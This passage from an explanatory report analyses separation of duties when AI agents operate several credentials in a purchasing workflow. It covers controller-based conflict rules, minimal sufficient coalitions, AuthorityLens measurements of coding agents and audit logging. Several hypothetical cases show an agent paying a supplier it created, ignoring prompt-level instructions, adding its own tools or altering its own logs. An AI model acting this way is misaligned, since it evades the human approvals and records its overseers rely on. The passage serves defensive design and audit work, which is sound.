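The three conflict rules become $\pi(s_1)\neq\pi(s_4)$, $\pi(s_2)\neq\pi(s_3)$ and $\pi(s_3)\neq\pi(s_4)$. A company can also require the same user for two steps by writing $\pi(s)=\pi(s')$. In *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints*, Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2018) call a plan authorised if every user may perform the steps assigned to them, eligible if it breaks no constraint, and valid if it is both.

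The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether a workflow has at least one valid plan, meaning an assignment of authorised users to steps that satisfies every rule. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021) gives the example of a purchase with six steps: creating the order, approving it, signing for the goods, countersigning, creating the payment and approving the payment. Four rules each require different users for a particular pair of steps, and a fifth requires whoever created the order to sign for the goods. Eight users can be assigned to the six steps in $8^6=262{,}144$ ways. The authorisations allow 192 of these, and 48 of those 192 also satisfy the five rules, so the workflow is satisfiable.

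Trying every plan works for an example of that size, but with $n$ users and $k$ steps there are $n^k$ plans. A company with 200 employees and a four-step purchase has 1.6 billion. Wang and Li (2007) proved in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that the problem is NP-complete, even if every constraint only requires two steps to have different users. A computer can quickly check a proposed plan, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

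The proof uses a well-known puzzle called graph colouring. Each step is a dot, and a line joins any two steps that need different users. If each user is a colour, assigning users to steps is the same as colouring the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Graph colouring is hard when there are many dots and few colours. Wang and Li point out that this would mean a workflow with far more steps than users, which is rare in practice.

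Workflows with few steps are much easier because rules about same and different users do not depend on who the users are. They depend only on which steps share a user. Four steps can be grouped in just 15 ways, however many people the company employs, and five of those groupings obey the three conflict rules:

- four different users
- s1 and s2 together, with s3 and s4 separate
- s1 and s3 together, with s2 and s4 separate
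- s2 and s4 together, with s1 and s3 separate
- s1 and s3 together, and s2 and s4 together

For each grouping, the computer only has to find a different authorised user for each group, which is a much easier problem. Ten steps can be grouped in 115,975 ways, which is still manageable, whereas 200 employees could be assigned to them in about $10^{23}$ ways. The computing time rises steeply with the number of steps but only moderately with the number of users, so computer scientists call the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Karapetyan and Gutin found that general-purpose solvers can handle most practical cases if the problem is suitably formulated.

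This mathematics gives the wrong answer for the agent if $U$ is a list of accounts. The plan (buying account, buying account, manager's credential, payment account) is valid because it is authorised and breaks no constraint.

### Counting controllers instead of accounts

The models allow for software but do not treat it as a separate party. Cohen and colleagues, for example, describe a step as triggered by a human user or by a software agent under a human user's control. That description does not fit an agent that works for both the requester and the approver, or one that decides for itself how to use a service account.

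To apply the model to agents, let $U$ be the set of identities, and let $c$ be a function that gives the controller of each identity. (Earlier, $c$ stood for a single controller and $K(c)$ for its identities. The function records the same facts in the other direction.) The separation rule then becomes

$$c(\pi(s))\neq c(\pi(s')).$$

This formula is an adaptation for AI agents and does not come from the papers discussed above, though they contain similar ideas. Simon and Zurko's "actor" serves much the same purpose for a person with several accounts. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes rules that divide users into classes, such as departments, and require two steps to go to the same class or to different ones. The adapted rule is of this type, but groups users by controller instead of department. Rules of this type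 remain fixed-parameter tractable, so counting controllers should not make the checking impractical.

Wang and Li went further and allowed rules about any relationship between two users. They wanted to stop close relatives from sharing a separated task between them, because relatives are more likely to collude. Rules this general can make the problem hard even for a workflow with few steps, although trying every plan may still be acceptable there. Rules about who controls each identity are simpler than rules about relatives, because controllers divide the identities into groups that do not overlap.

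That holds only if each identity has exactly one controller. A manager's login may have two, if she decides some requests herself and leaves others to an agent. The simplest solution is to treat her own login, which she controls, and her delegated credential, which the agent controls, as separate identities. If the purchasing system cannot tell them apart, the cautious choice is to assume that the agent controls both.

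Now suppose the purchasing manager, Mara, has disconnected the agent from her login and considers every request herself. The agent, X, still operates the buying and payment accounts. Only X may perform s1, s2 and s4, and only Mara may perform s3.

| Step | Identity | Controller | With a payment clerk, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, create supplier | Buying account | X | X |
| s2, raise request | Buying account | X | X |
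| s3, approve request | Mara's login | Mara | Mara |
| s4, release payment | Payment account, or P's login | X | P |

Without P, the only authorised plan is X, X, Mara, X. It obeys the rules against (s2,s3) and (s3,s4) but breaks the rule against (s1,s4), because X would both create the supplier and pay it. This leaves no valid plan. X, X, Mara, X would pass the same check on accounts, because the buying and payment accounts are different.

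If P, an independent payment clerk, may also perform s4, the plan X, X, Mara, P is valid. This depends more on P's independence than on her account. If she later connects the same agent to her login and lets it release payments, the controller at s4 is X again and the plan is no longer valid, even though nobody's permissions have changed.

The company could also solve the problem without P by giving s1 to Mara instead of X. The plan Mara, X, Mara, X would then satisfy all three rules with only two controllers. This may be unwise, though, because Mara would approve purchases from suppliers whose bank details only she had entered.

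A valid plan does not guarantee that anyone will follow it. If the company adds P but lets X keep the payment account, the assignment X, X, Mara, P is valid, but X, X, Mara, X is still possible. The satisfiability check tests only whether the company can complete a purchase properly, so passing it does not prevent X from completing one improperly. The company therefore has to take s4 away from X, or use a system that checks the controllers in each case and refuses the payment when X created the supplier.

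### When someone is away

Separation rules make a process depend on particular people. In the example with P, if s4 is taken away from X, there is no valid plan on a day when either Mara or P is ill. Dos Santos and Ranise describe this as a conflict between compliance and continuity. When a case gets stuck, an administrator can grant someone extra permissions, which weakens the separation, or cancel the case, which stops the work.

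The number of valid plans is a poor guide to this risk. Karapetyan and Gutin's example has 48 valid plans, but the rules require the same person to create the order and sign for the goods, and only one user is authorized to do both. If that user is away, all 48 plans fail.

Wang and Li call a workflow resilient if people can still complete it when up to $t$ users are absent. They distinguish three levels:

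- With static resiliency, the absent users are missing before the case starts.
- With decremental resiliency, users may drop out while the case is under way, and they do not return to it.
- With dynamic resiliency, users may leave and come back, but no more than $t$ are away at any moment.

A purchase that takes an hour may need only static resiliency. One that waits three weeks for a delivery needs more, because P may fall ill after Mara approves the request but before the invoice arrives.

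The type of separation affects how many people the company needs. Suppose it wants to complete purchases even when any one person is away. With static separation, nobody may have permission for more than two of the four steps, and each step needs two people who can perform it. That makes eight assignments, so the company needs at least four people. With a check on each case, three people are enough. All three may hold every permission, and any two of them can complete a purchase if one performs s1 and s3 and the other performs s2 and s4. However, the ordinary permission search would report all three accounts, so the company would have to rely entirely on the check.

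A check on each case also has to look ahead. Suppose P may create suppliers and release payments, but not both for the same supplier, and nobody else may release payments. If P creates a supplier, P has not yet broken a rule, but nobody is allowed to pay that supplier. Some of the systems that dos Santos and Ranise survey prevent this by refusing any step that would make the case impossible to finish.

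Agents change the calculation because one controller may operate many accounts. If X stops working, the company loses every step X performs, so it should count all of X's accounts as one possible absence. Two agents that depend on the same model provider may also fail together.

People are also tempted to work around the rules when colleagues are absent. Sandhu wanted supervisors to be able to stand in for clerks during lunch breaks and holidays, but thought this extremely dangerous unless the system also stopped them from approving their own work. He also allowed a clerk to take over responsibility for a step that a supervisor had already performed, so that the supervisor could then approve it. The clerk's name would replace the supervisor's in the record, although the supervisor had entered the data. The clerk adds a second judgement only if they check the entries.

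An agent makes the rule even easier to bypass. If Mara goes on holiday and lets X approve requests in her name, every account remains available, so a check on accounts still finds a valid plan. But the controllers are now X, X, X, P, which breaks the rule against the same controller handling both s2 and s3. If Mara instead names a deputy who decides the requests personally, the plan remains valid.

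## How can an analyst find who could complete a transaction alone?

The satisfiability check tests whether a company can complete a purchase properly. To find gaps in the separation, an analyst needs to know who could complete the purchase by any route the systems allow, and how few participants it would take. The answer is a list of minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of participants that can bring about an outcome together but could not do so if any one of them dropped out. While agent X operates all three credentials in the purchase example, X is a coalition of one. Once Mara considers every request herself, X cannot complete the purchase without her, and the coalition is X and Mara.

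Computer scientists described separation of duty in terms of the number of participants long before AI agents. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define a static separation-of-duty policy as one requiring at least a certain number of users to cooperate to have all the permissions for a sensitive task. They enforce that minimum with conflict rules between roles. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) treats the ordinary two-role rule as the simplest case, where two roles require at least two users.

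A company can carry out the analysis before an agent goes live, in six steps:

1. Name the harmful or sensitive outcome.
2. List every route to it.
3. Replace each identity on a route with its controller.
4. Add whoever can change the agent's instructions, tools or credentials.
5. Find the minimal sufficient coalitions.
6. Compare them with the conflict rules.

Most of this follows the ten-step procedure in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). Wu, Wang and Zhang work for a security company, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its logic is useful, but its cases are constructed, and it gives no evidence of how well analysts manage the procedure in a real company.

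### The outcome and the routes to it

Wu and colleagues define the outcome as a change of state, such as a transfer appearing in a ledger, separate from the request, approval and command that normally come before it. The outcome has occurred if the bank sends a payment that nobody approved, but not if it refuses an approved one. For the purchase example, "money reaches a bank account that the company has never paid before" is therefore a better choice of outcome than "someone completes the workflow", because a fraudster does not care about the workflow.

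The amount may matter too. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, point out that dividing roles does not determine what payment a machine proposes. An agent authorised to propose payments may still propose the wrong amount or recipient. If purchases below £5,000 need no approval, a payment of £4,500 and one of £18,000 are different outcomes, and the smaller one may need fewer participants.

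The ordinary route to paying a new account runs through s1, s2, s3 and s4, but an analyst should also look for other routes. For example, the treasury program may accept a manual payment without a request, or someone may be able to replace an existing supplier's bank details so that payment for the supplier's next approved invoice goes to a new account.

Each step of a route needs its own check of who may perform it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent that may read a document may still lack the right to send it to anyone. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses separate maps for which agents can pass messages to each other, which sets of credential holders can jointly authorise a payment, and which agents can request one. In its reimbursement example, an agent can forward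 the claim that somebody has approved a payment without having any right to approve it. Forwarding the claim does not let the agent approve payments if the payment tool checks the approver's own signature, but if the tool accepted the claim itself, the agent could in effect approve them, and the analyst would have to add a route.

### From identities to independent participants

The third step uses the map from identities to controllers. Wu and colleagues show why this map is needed with the example of an agent that makes transfers through a policy service, a gateway and an interface to the ledger. If one party administers the agent and all three components, that party is a coalition of one and can complete a transfer alone, however many checks the components perform on each other. If someone else controls the gateway and the ledger interface, including their rules and updates, a transfer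 through the same components requires a coalition of two.

Another of their examples is a payment that needs approval from two of three managers. If one identity team can recover all three managers' credentials, it can supply both approvals.

It also matters whether a person takes part in this particular transaction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes a grant, in which a user delegates part of her authority for a task, from an approval, in which someone confirms a sensitive operation. Mara made a grant in May when she let X approve routine requests. X can approve an order in August without any further action from her, so she is not in the coalition for that order.

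The company could instead instruct X to wait for Mara before paying, but Mara would still not be necessary, because X could pay if it ignored or misread the instruction. Gong and colleagues make the same point about policies in prompts. In a simple demonstration of where checks have to be placed, they ran 36 synthetic attacks, such as a changed recipient or a missing approval, against three designs. The design with no independent check accepted all 36, the one with ordinary checks inside the software layer that runs the agent accepted 20, and the one with a separate control program, which issued a single-use authorisation for the exact payment, accepted none. The tests did not use a live language model, and the results follow more or less directly from which checks each design contained, so they illustrate the argument but do not estimate how often such attacks succeed.

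### Who can change the agent

Suppose an administrator, Ines, maintains X and can rewrite its instructions without anyone else's approval. She has no permission for any of the four steps, so a permission search would not flag her account. But she can instruct X to create a supplier with a bank account she controls, order consulting services from it and pay the invoice once Mara has approved the request. X still carries out three of the steps, but Ines makes the decisions. She therefore takes X's place in the coalition, and she and Mara can bring about the payment together.

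This assumes that X follows its new instructions. A language model may refuse an order that looks like fraud, but a cautious analyst should not count X as an independent participant whose consent Ines needs, since the same administrator may also be able to choose a different model. Requiring a second person to approve every change to X is a better safeguard. The coalition is then Ines, that person and Mara.

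Wu and colleagues include everyone whose power to update, recover or override something is part of a way to complete the transaction. In their main example, a device produces digital signatures. Normally one party sends the command and another controls whether the device accepts it, so a signature takes both. But a third party can install maintenance software and then sign through the maintenance interface. The minimal sufficient coalitions, meaning groups that can produce a signature but couldn't if any member were removed, are the first two parties together and the third party alone. A diagram of the normal process would show only the first two.

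An agent's powers can also grow without its administrator deciding to expand them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists recurring problems with coding agents, including unreviewed plugins and access to credentials that are broader than the task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that when an agent installs plugins or changes its own instructions, the approved identity and scope no longer describe the agent that acts. If X can add tools to itself, the analyst should include the routes those tools would open.

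One remedy in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* is to tie the agent's credentials to a cryptographic fingerprint of its instructions, model, tools and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone authorised the agent again. This would stop Ines from quietly rewriting the instructions, unless she could also reauthorise the agent herself. It may be awkward because a purchasing agent's memory changes with almost every invoice, so the company would have to decide which changes require reauthorisation.

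### Finding the smallest groups

Let $G(r)$ be the set of controllers whose participation a route $r$ needs. The minimal sufficient coalitions are the sets $G(r)$ that do not contain another such set. For example, suppose a single payment of £18,000 goes to a new bank account. Mara decides requests herself, X operates the buying and payment accounts, and the treasury program accepts manual payments.

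| Route | Controllers it needs |
|---|---|
| X makes an ordinary purchase and Mara approves it | X, Mara |
| X makes a manual payment | X |
| Ines directs X to make an ordinary purchase and Mara approves it | Ines, Mara |
| Ines directs X to make a manual payment | Ines |

The set {X, Mara} contains {X}, and {Ines, Mara} contains {Ines}, so the analyst removes both pairs. The minimal sufficient coalitions are {X} and {Ines}. The company designed the process for two participants, but X or Ines can make the payment without Mara. If the treasury program refuses any payment without an approved request, the two manual routes no longer work, and the minimal sufficient coalitions become {X, Mara} and {Ines, Mara}.

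If an analyst leaves a route off the list, the system can look better separated than it is, because the missing route might let a smaller coalition complete the transaction. Adding a route never makes the smallest coalition larger. Wu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their procedure will discover hidden powers.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a related test for groups of agents. The test first finds the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to a forbidden result. A group is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled capabilities include one of those combinations, even if each agent is safe alone. The test suits results that no group should be able to reach, but for a purchase, the company wants some group to be able to pay, and the analyst needs to know which groups can.

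### How AuthorityLens measures a whole system

*AuthorityLens* applies minimal sufficient coalitions to a long list of outcomes and reduces the results to three measures. Let $O$ be the list of outcomes, and let $O^{+}$ contain those that at least one coalition can bring about. System Authority is the share of outcomes that the system can achieve at all:

$$v=\frac{|O^{+}|}{|O|}.$$

For each achievable outcome $o$, let $m(o)$ be the number of participants in its smallest coalition. Authority Separation is the average of these numbers:

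$$\bar m=\frac{1}{|O^{+}|}\sum_{o\in O^{+}}m(o).$$

Principal Authority concerns one participant, $j$. Let $d(j,o)$ be the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition for $o$ that includes $j$. Then

$$a(j)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\frac{1}{d(j,o)},$$

where an outcome counts as zero if $j$ belongs to no such coalition. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant and 1/3 if it needs two. It scores nothing for joining a group that could have managed without it.

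The study examined three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode) in a total of 13 configurations. A configuration is a combination of settings, such as how often the agent must ask for approval. The 599 outcomes range from deleting a file to deploying software, and 62 involve applications and business records. Each outcome has a definition of success that does not depend on the tool. For example, replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. The researchers inspected the programs' source code and ran controlled tests to find the smallest group for each outcome in each configuration.

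The table gives the results for ten of the 13 configurations.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
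| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

In Codex's Ask mode, the user reviews requests that need approval, and in Auto mode a second language model does. In both modes, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need the reviewer as well as the agent, so the agent can achieve 53% alone. Full Access adds only two outcomes. The main change is that the agent can achieve every achievable outcome alone.

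A mode's name is a poor guide to what an agent can do alone. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing but allows the same 537 outcomes as Build, each with a single participant. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes command-line access, which reduces the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76. But it averages only 1.092 participants per outcome, compared with 1.857 in Default, because most of the remaining outcomes need no approval. An analyst can therefore interpret Authority Separation only alongside System Authority.

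Model review adds a second language model that must accept what Gemini CLI does. It raises the average in Default mode from 1.857 to 2.837 participants without changing which outcomes are achievable. In Yolo mode, which hardly ever asks the user, it raises the average from 1.013 to 1.993. Yolo with model review therefore has a higher average than Default without it, although Default requires a person's consent for 473 outcomes and Yolo for only seven. A company that used the average to choose between these two setups would replace nearly all of its human approvals with a second model.

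This happens because AuthorityLens counts every reviewer as a full participant, even one who is careless or depends on the agent. A manager who approves everything in two seconds counts as much as one who calls the supplier to check, and a second model counts in full even if it makes the same errors as the first. The tests supplied the reviewers' approvals as inputs and did not study how reviewers reached them.

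The figures also count possible outcomes without estimating how often they happen or how much harm they would do, so all 599 have equal weight. They come from particular versions of coding tools and are not a reliable guide to the numbers a purchasing system would produce. An analyst can still apply the method to such a system, but would also need to count the people who can change its configuration, because AuthorityLens holds each configuration fixed. For example, it does not count the person who can switch Codex from Ask to Full Access, although that switch removes the reviewer from all 279 outcomes.

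### Another holder or a required participant

Adding an agent can have two opposite effects, which AuthorityLens calls replication and separation. In replication, the new agent can do alone what the old one could already do alone. Only separation increases the number of participants that have to act together, because the old agent now needs the new one's consent or contribution.

Principal Authority scores can show whether adding an agent also adds a check. In Codex's Ask mode, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is $(318+279/2)/599=0.764$. Codex can create further agents with the same rights. Each of them also scores 0.764, and the main agent's score stays the same, so the company has more agents that can act but no additional check. OpenCode's helper agents, including one meant only for exploring code, likewise have the same score as the main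 agent, 0.896. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, model review lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 because the agent then needs the reviewer for nearly everything.

An analyst should list what a reviewer can do alone as well as what it can refuse. In Codex's Auto mode, for example, the model that reviews requests is a required participant in 279 outcomes, but it can also achieve 134 others alone. Of those 134, 104 consist of reading something.

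By the same test, hiring the payment clerk P only adds another holder of s4 for as long as X keeps the payment account.

### Comparing the coalitions with the conflict rules

Counting is not enough for the last step. In each of the following arrangements for paying a new supplier, the treasury program pays only against an approved request, the amount is above £5,000, and nobody can change X's instructions.

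| Arrangement | Who performs s1, s2, s3, s4 | Smallest coalition | Principal Authority of each member | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X operates all three credentials | X, X, X, X | X | 1 | All three |
| Mara decides requests herself | X, X, Mara, X | X, Mara | 1/2 | (s1,s4) |
| Mara also creates suppliers, instead of X | Mara, X, Mara, X | X, Mara | 1/2 | None |
| Mara decides requests and P pays, instead of X | X, X, Mara, P | X, Mara, P | 1/3 | None |

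When Mara only decides requests, the purchase needs two parties but still breaks the rule against (s1,s4), because X both creates the supplier and pays it. If Mara also creates the suppliers, no rule is broken, although the coalition has the same two members with the same scores. AuthorityLens gives the same results for both arrangements because it records who must take part but not which steps each party performs.

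Requiring more participants would not solve this. Suppose P raises the requests, Mara approves them, and X still creates and pays the suppliers. The purchase now needs three participants, but X still performs both s1 and s4, which the rule forbids.

Conflict rules can also miss a problem, because they compare pairs of steps. Suppose P takes over payments, but the treasury program still accepts manual ones. P can then send money to any account by performing s4 alone. This breaks no rule because there is no second step to compare with s4, but the list of coalitions includes P as a coalition of one. An analyst therefore needs to list the coalitions and also apply the rules to every route and every coalition that can use it.

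Some weak arrangements can be fixed without a complete redesign. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) suggests analyzing combined permissions at the design stage to identify which arrangements merit runtime checks, approval gates or narrower rights. For the manual payments, the company could require a second signature and change nothing else.

The comparison also has to include administrators. If Ines can rewrite X's instructions, the assignment with P becomes Ines, Ines, Mara, P, which still satisfies all three rules. But if P releases payments through her own agent and Ines maintains that agent too, Ines can direct both agents, and the assignment becomes Ines, Ines, Mara, Ines. She can then create a supplier and pay it, although her own account has permission to do neither.

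## What must the execution records show?

A list of coalitions shows who could complete a purchase alone. To find out whether anyone has done so, an analyst needs records of actual purchases. For an AI agent, those records must contain more than an account name.

### Conflicts that could happen and conflicts that did

A conflict is potential when one party can perform two steps that a rule keeps apart, and actual when one party has performed both in the same case. Jans, Lybaert and colleagues, in *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, studied purchasing records from 2007 at a large European bank, where one employee signs an order and another releases it before it goes to the supplier. One person had signed 1,512 times and released 1,733 times, which was clearly a potential conflict. But Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, compared the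 names for each order and found that the signature and the release always came from different people.

One person can also perform conflicting steps in the same case without ever holding conflicting permissions at the same time. Fluxicon's *How To Check Segregation of Duties with Disco* (2014), from a company that sells software for such checks, describes an employee who can change bank account numbers and later moves to a job that involves transferring money. Cases from the old job may still be open, and the employee can now finish them. A permission search finds no conflict before or after the move.

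Even an actual conflict shows only that an employee broke a rule. The employee may have performed both steps honestly, and someone has to investigate to find out.

### One purchase, tested twice

Suppose agent X carried out the following purchase in August, when it was using all three credentials. The supplier is number 884 and the request is number 7031.

| Step | Time | Identity | Controller and run | Person represented |
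|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, create supplier 884 | 3 August, 09:12 | Buying account | X, run 61 | None |
| s2, raise request 7031 | 4 August, 10:02 | Buying account | X, run 64 | None |
| s3, approve request 7031 | 4 August, 10:03 | Mara | X, run 65 | Mara |
| s4, release payment for 7031 | 18 August, 08:00 | Payment account | X, run 90 | None |

A run is one session of the agent's work, from start to finish. A log like the bank's has only the first three columns, so an auditor sees three parties, although X did everything. The log also lists Mara as the approver of a request she never saw. X approved it in her name because she told it in May to do so for routine orders.

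The conflict rules give opposite results depending on which column the auditor uses.

| Rule | Identities | Result by identity | Controllers | Result by controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s1,s4) | Buying account, payment account | Pass | X, X | Breach |
| (s2,s3) | Buying account, Mara | Pass | X, X | Breach |
| (s3,s4) | Mara, payment account | Pass | X, X | Breach |

The second test applies the earlier rule $c(\pi(s))\neq c(\pi(s'))$ to the recorded steps instead of to a plan.

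The record of each step must itself identify the controller. If Mara disconnects X in September, a list of who operates each credential today will be wrong for August.

The second test can also clear a case that the first one flags. If a clerk raises a request and a supervisor approves it through a shared login, the recorded identities match even though two people made the decisions. The company then needs another record of who used the login. Personal logins don't fully solve this because, as Jans and colleagues point out, employees typically enter a password once, and somebody else could then use their session.

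### The fields of a useful record

The controller test needs only a few fields, but an investigator who wants to know why X approved the request needs more. This is what a full record of s3 could contain:

| Field | Entry for s3 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Request 7031, supplier 884 | Links the approval to the other steps |
| Step | Approve request | Determines which conflict rules apply |
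| Time | 4 August, 10:03 | Puts the steps in order |
| Identity | Mara's delegated credential | Shows whose rights the system applied |
| Controlling agent and run | X, run 65 | Shows who decided, and in which session |
| Person represented | Mara | Shows in whose name X acted |
| Instruction and model version | Instructions 12, model of 1 July | Allows a check on who had changed X |
| Data relied on | Invoice 5520, supplier record 884 | Shows whether the approval had a source of its own |
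| Approval decision | Approved under Mara's standing permission | Distinguishes a general permission from a decision on this request |
| Exact object approved | Request 7031, version 2: £18,000 to the account ending 4410 | Allows a comparison with the payment |

The data field matters most when the stages have different controllers. If separate employees all rely on the same forged invoice, checking their names against the conflict rules finds no violation, but the data field shows the common source. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends a similar record for prompt injection, so that investigators can find out what outside content an agent read, what instructions that content contained and what the agent did next.

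The software that supplies documents to the model should fill in this field. The agent's explanation of its decision is less reliable, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little effect on the result. Gong and colleagues likewise store the model's reasoning separately from the record of which rules a payment passed, and treat only that record as the official explanation.

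The records must show any changes to request 7031 as well as its approval, because a request can change before or after somebody approves it. In an example from Jans and colleagues, Mike enters an invoice for $100, and John changes it to $120 at 8:43 and signs it at 8:44. The signed invoice shows only $120. They also describe a possible fraud in which an employee repeatedly raises the value of orders after the last approval, each time by too little to require a new one, and the supplier shares the gain with the employee.

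A company can prevent such changes by storing a hash of the approved request, which is a short code calculated from the request's exact content. A different amount or bank account gives a different code, so the treasury program can recalculate the hash at s4 and refuse the payment if the codes don't match. In synthetic tests by Gong and colleagues, the design that tied the authorisation to the exact payment rejected all eight attempts to substitute a recipient or payment route, while the two designs without that link accepted all eight.

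### How process mining tests the rules

Process mining uses the logs of the systems involved to reconstruct how a process actually ran. The analyst first chooses which activities to include and what counts as a case. At the bank, each case was one line of a purchase order, because payments refer to individual lines.

The analyst then combines the events from all the systems into one table, with the case, activity, name and time in each row. In the purchase example, the supplier existed before the request, so the record for s1 has no request number. The analyst links it through supplier number 884 instead. Sorting the rows by case and time gives the history of each purchase.

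*SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) contains a short database query that finds pairs of steps that different people perform. An analyst can use the same comparison to check a separation rule, and can test whether the steps had different controllers by replacing the column of names with the column of controllers.

An order changed after its release may need a new signature and a new release, so Jans and colleagues compare each release with the last signature before it. An employee who released the first version may sign the second, as long as someone else releases it.

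The bank's data covered orders that led to an invoice in Belgium in 2007. Jans and colleagues took a random sample of 10,000 of the 402,108 order lines. The sample contained 62,531 events and 290 users. They found 21 cases in which the same person released the order and recorded the arrival of the goods. Such a person could release an order for goods that never arrive and then confirm that they did. The bank's software was not configured to prevent this. The 21 cases break the rule but do not establish fraud. If the sample is representative, the full data would contain about 840 such cases.

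The analysis also produced false alarms. In three cases, a goods receipt seemed to follow a signature without the release that should come between them. Jans and colleagues found that in all three a release had already taken place. Signatures and releases apply to a whole order, but goods receipts apply to a single line, so a new signature for one line can appear in the history of another.

*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) reports payments without approval and breaches of segregation of duties in the purchasing log of a leading global bank. These studies show that process mining finds actual conflicts among human employees. The logs recorded user accounts but not who controlled them, so the studies provide no evidence of how often one agent acts under several names.

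### Missing events and mismatched identifiers

Real logs have gaps. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a purchasing data set that researchers use to test their methods, contains 1,595,923 events from 251,734 cases. It includes 607 human users and 20 batch users, which are accounts for automatic processing.

The user field is sometimes empty or contains the word "NONE". If one step has "NONE" and the other has Mara, a simple comparison passes the case because the names differ. If both have "NONE", it treats the case as a breach. The test therefore needs a third result, "unknown", for cases where a name is missing. It would need the same result wherever the controller field is empty. Even a filled-in user field can mislead, because an agent with a service account would probably count as a batch user and an agent with a manager's login as a human one.

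Sometimes the records omit a whole step. In *Case Study*, Handler and Preslmayr (2023) describe an audit of 2019 purchase orders that they carried out for the City of Vienna. The purchasing guidelines required someone to check every invoice before payment, but the system did not always contain a record of the check. Where the record was missing, the auditors could not tell whether staff had skipped the check or done it without recording it.

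When an event belongs to several transactions, assigning it to a single case loses some of the links between them. For example, one payment may settle three invoices, and one invoice may cover two orders. *Monitoring Constraints in Business Processes Using Object-Centric Constraint Graphs* (2022) uses logs in which an event can refer to several objects, such as a request, an order, a goods receipt and an invoice. With such a log, an analyst could trace a payment back to every request it paid for. These links would also have helped in the PwC scenario, where the loss appeared only when somebody looked at the whole deal.

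### Legitimate exceptions and split orders

Some cases that look like breaches are allowed. In Vienna, 17% of the invoiced orders had no release, but these were all for office supplies, which did not need one. The analyst has to write such exceptions into the test or remove them from the results afterwards.

The same audit found one real problem among orders above €20,000, which two people had to release. Two people had released this order, but one was not entitled to release an order of that size. A test that only compares names would have missed the problem, so the analyst also needs to know what each person was allowed to do at the time.

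Software can create false alarms by recording an automatic change under a person's name. A user on the forum of Celonis, another process-mining vendor, describes an order that one employee creates and another approves. The first employee then changes the price, and the system withdraws the approval. The log records the withdrawal as a change to the approval status by the first employee, who therefore appears to have both created and approved the order. The query in the post also excludes users of type B from the creation step. In SAP, type B normally means a background account, so the query could miss an order that an agent created.

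Split orders have the opposite problem, because each one looks correct. When X splits an order to stay below the approval limit, a test of s3 has nothing to compare. The analyst has to add up the orders the same controller placed with the same supplier within, say, 30 days. This also flags some legitimate purchases, such as a weekly delivery of paper, so somebody has to check whether the orders belonged together. Grouping by account instead of controller would miss the split if X used a different account for each order.

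### Intact records and complete records

Jans and colleagues compare an event log to a surveillance camera, because the system records what employees do without relying on them to report it. They leave aside the possibility that an employee can alter the log, but a company that uses agents may have to consider it. X may write its own log, and Ines, the administrator who maintains X, may also control the server that stores it.

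Brömme usefully sets out what different protections can and cannot establish, though his paper is a conceptual preprint and does not test a working system.

| Protection | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a record | The record still matches the stored hash | Whether the record was true |
| Digital signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest |
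| Reference to the previous record | The records have a stated order | Whether other events happened alongside them |
| Copy of the hash with an outside service | The hash existed by a certain time | Exactly when the event happened |
| Logging software | The event passed through the logger | Whether other events bypassed it |

A hash alone gives little protection against Ines if she can change a record and replace its hash. The change becomes detectable if an outside service already holds the original hash. Companies may send hashes to the service in batches to save money, but with hourly batches, Ines might have up to an hour to alter a record and calculate a new hash.

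These measures protect the integrity of a record, meaning that nobody has altered it unnoticed, but they do not ensure that the records are complete. If X makes a manual payment and nobody records it, the existing records remain intact and their hashes still match.

To check completeness, a company needs an independent way to know which records should exist. Brömme measures coverage as

$$C=\frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}},$$

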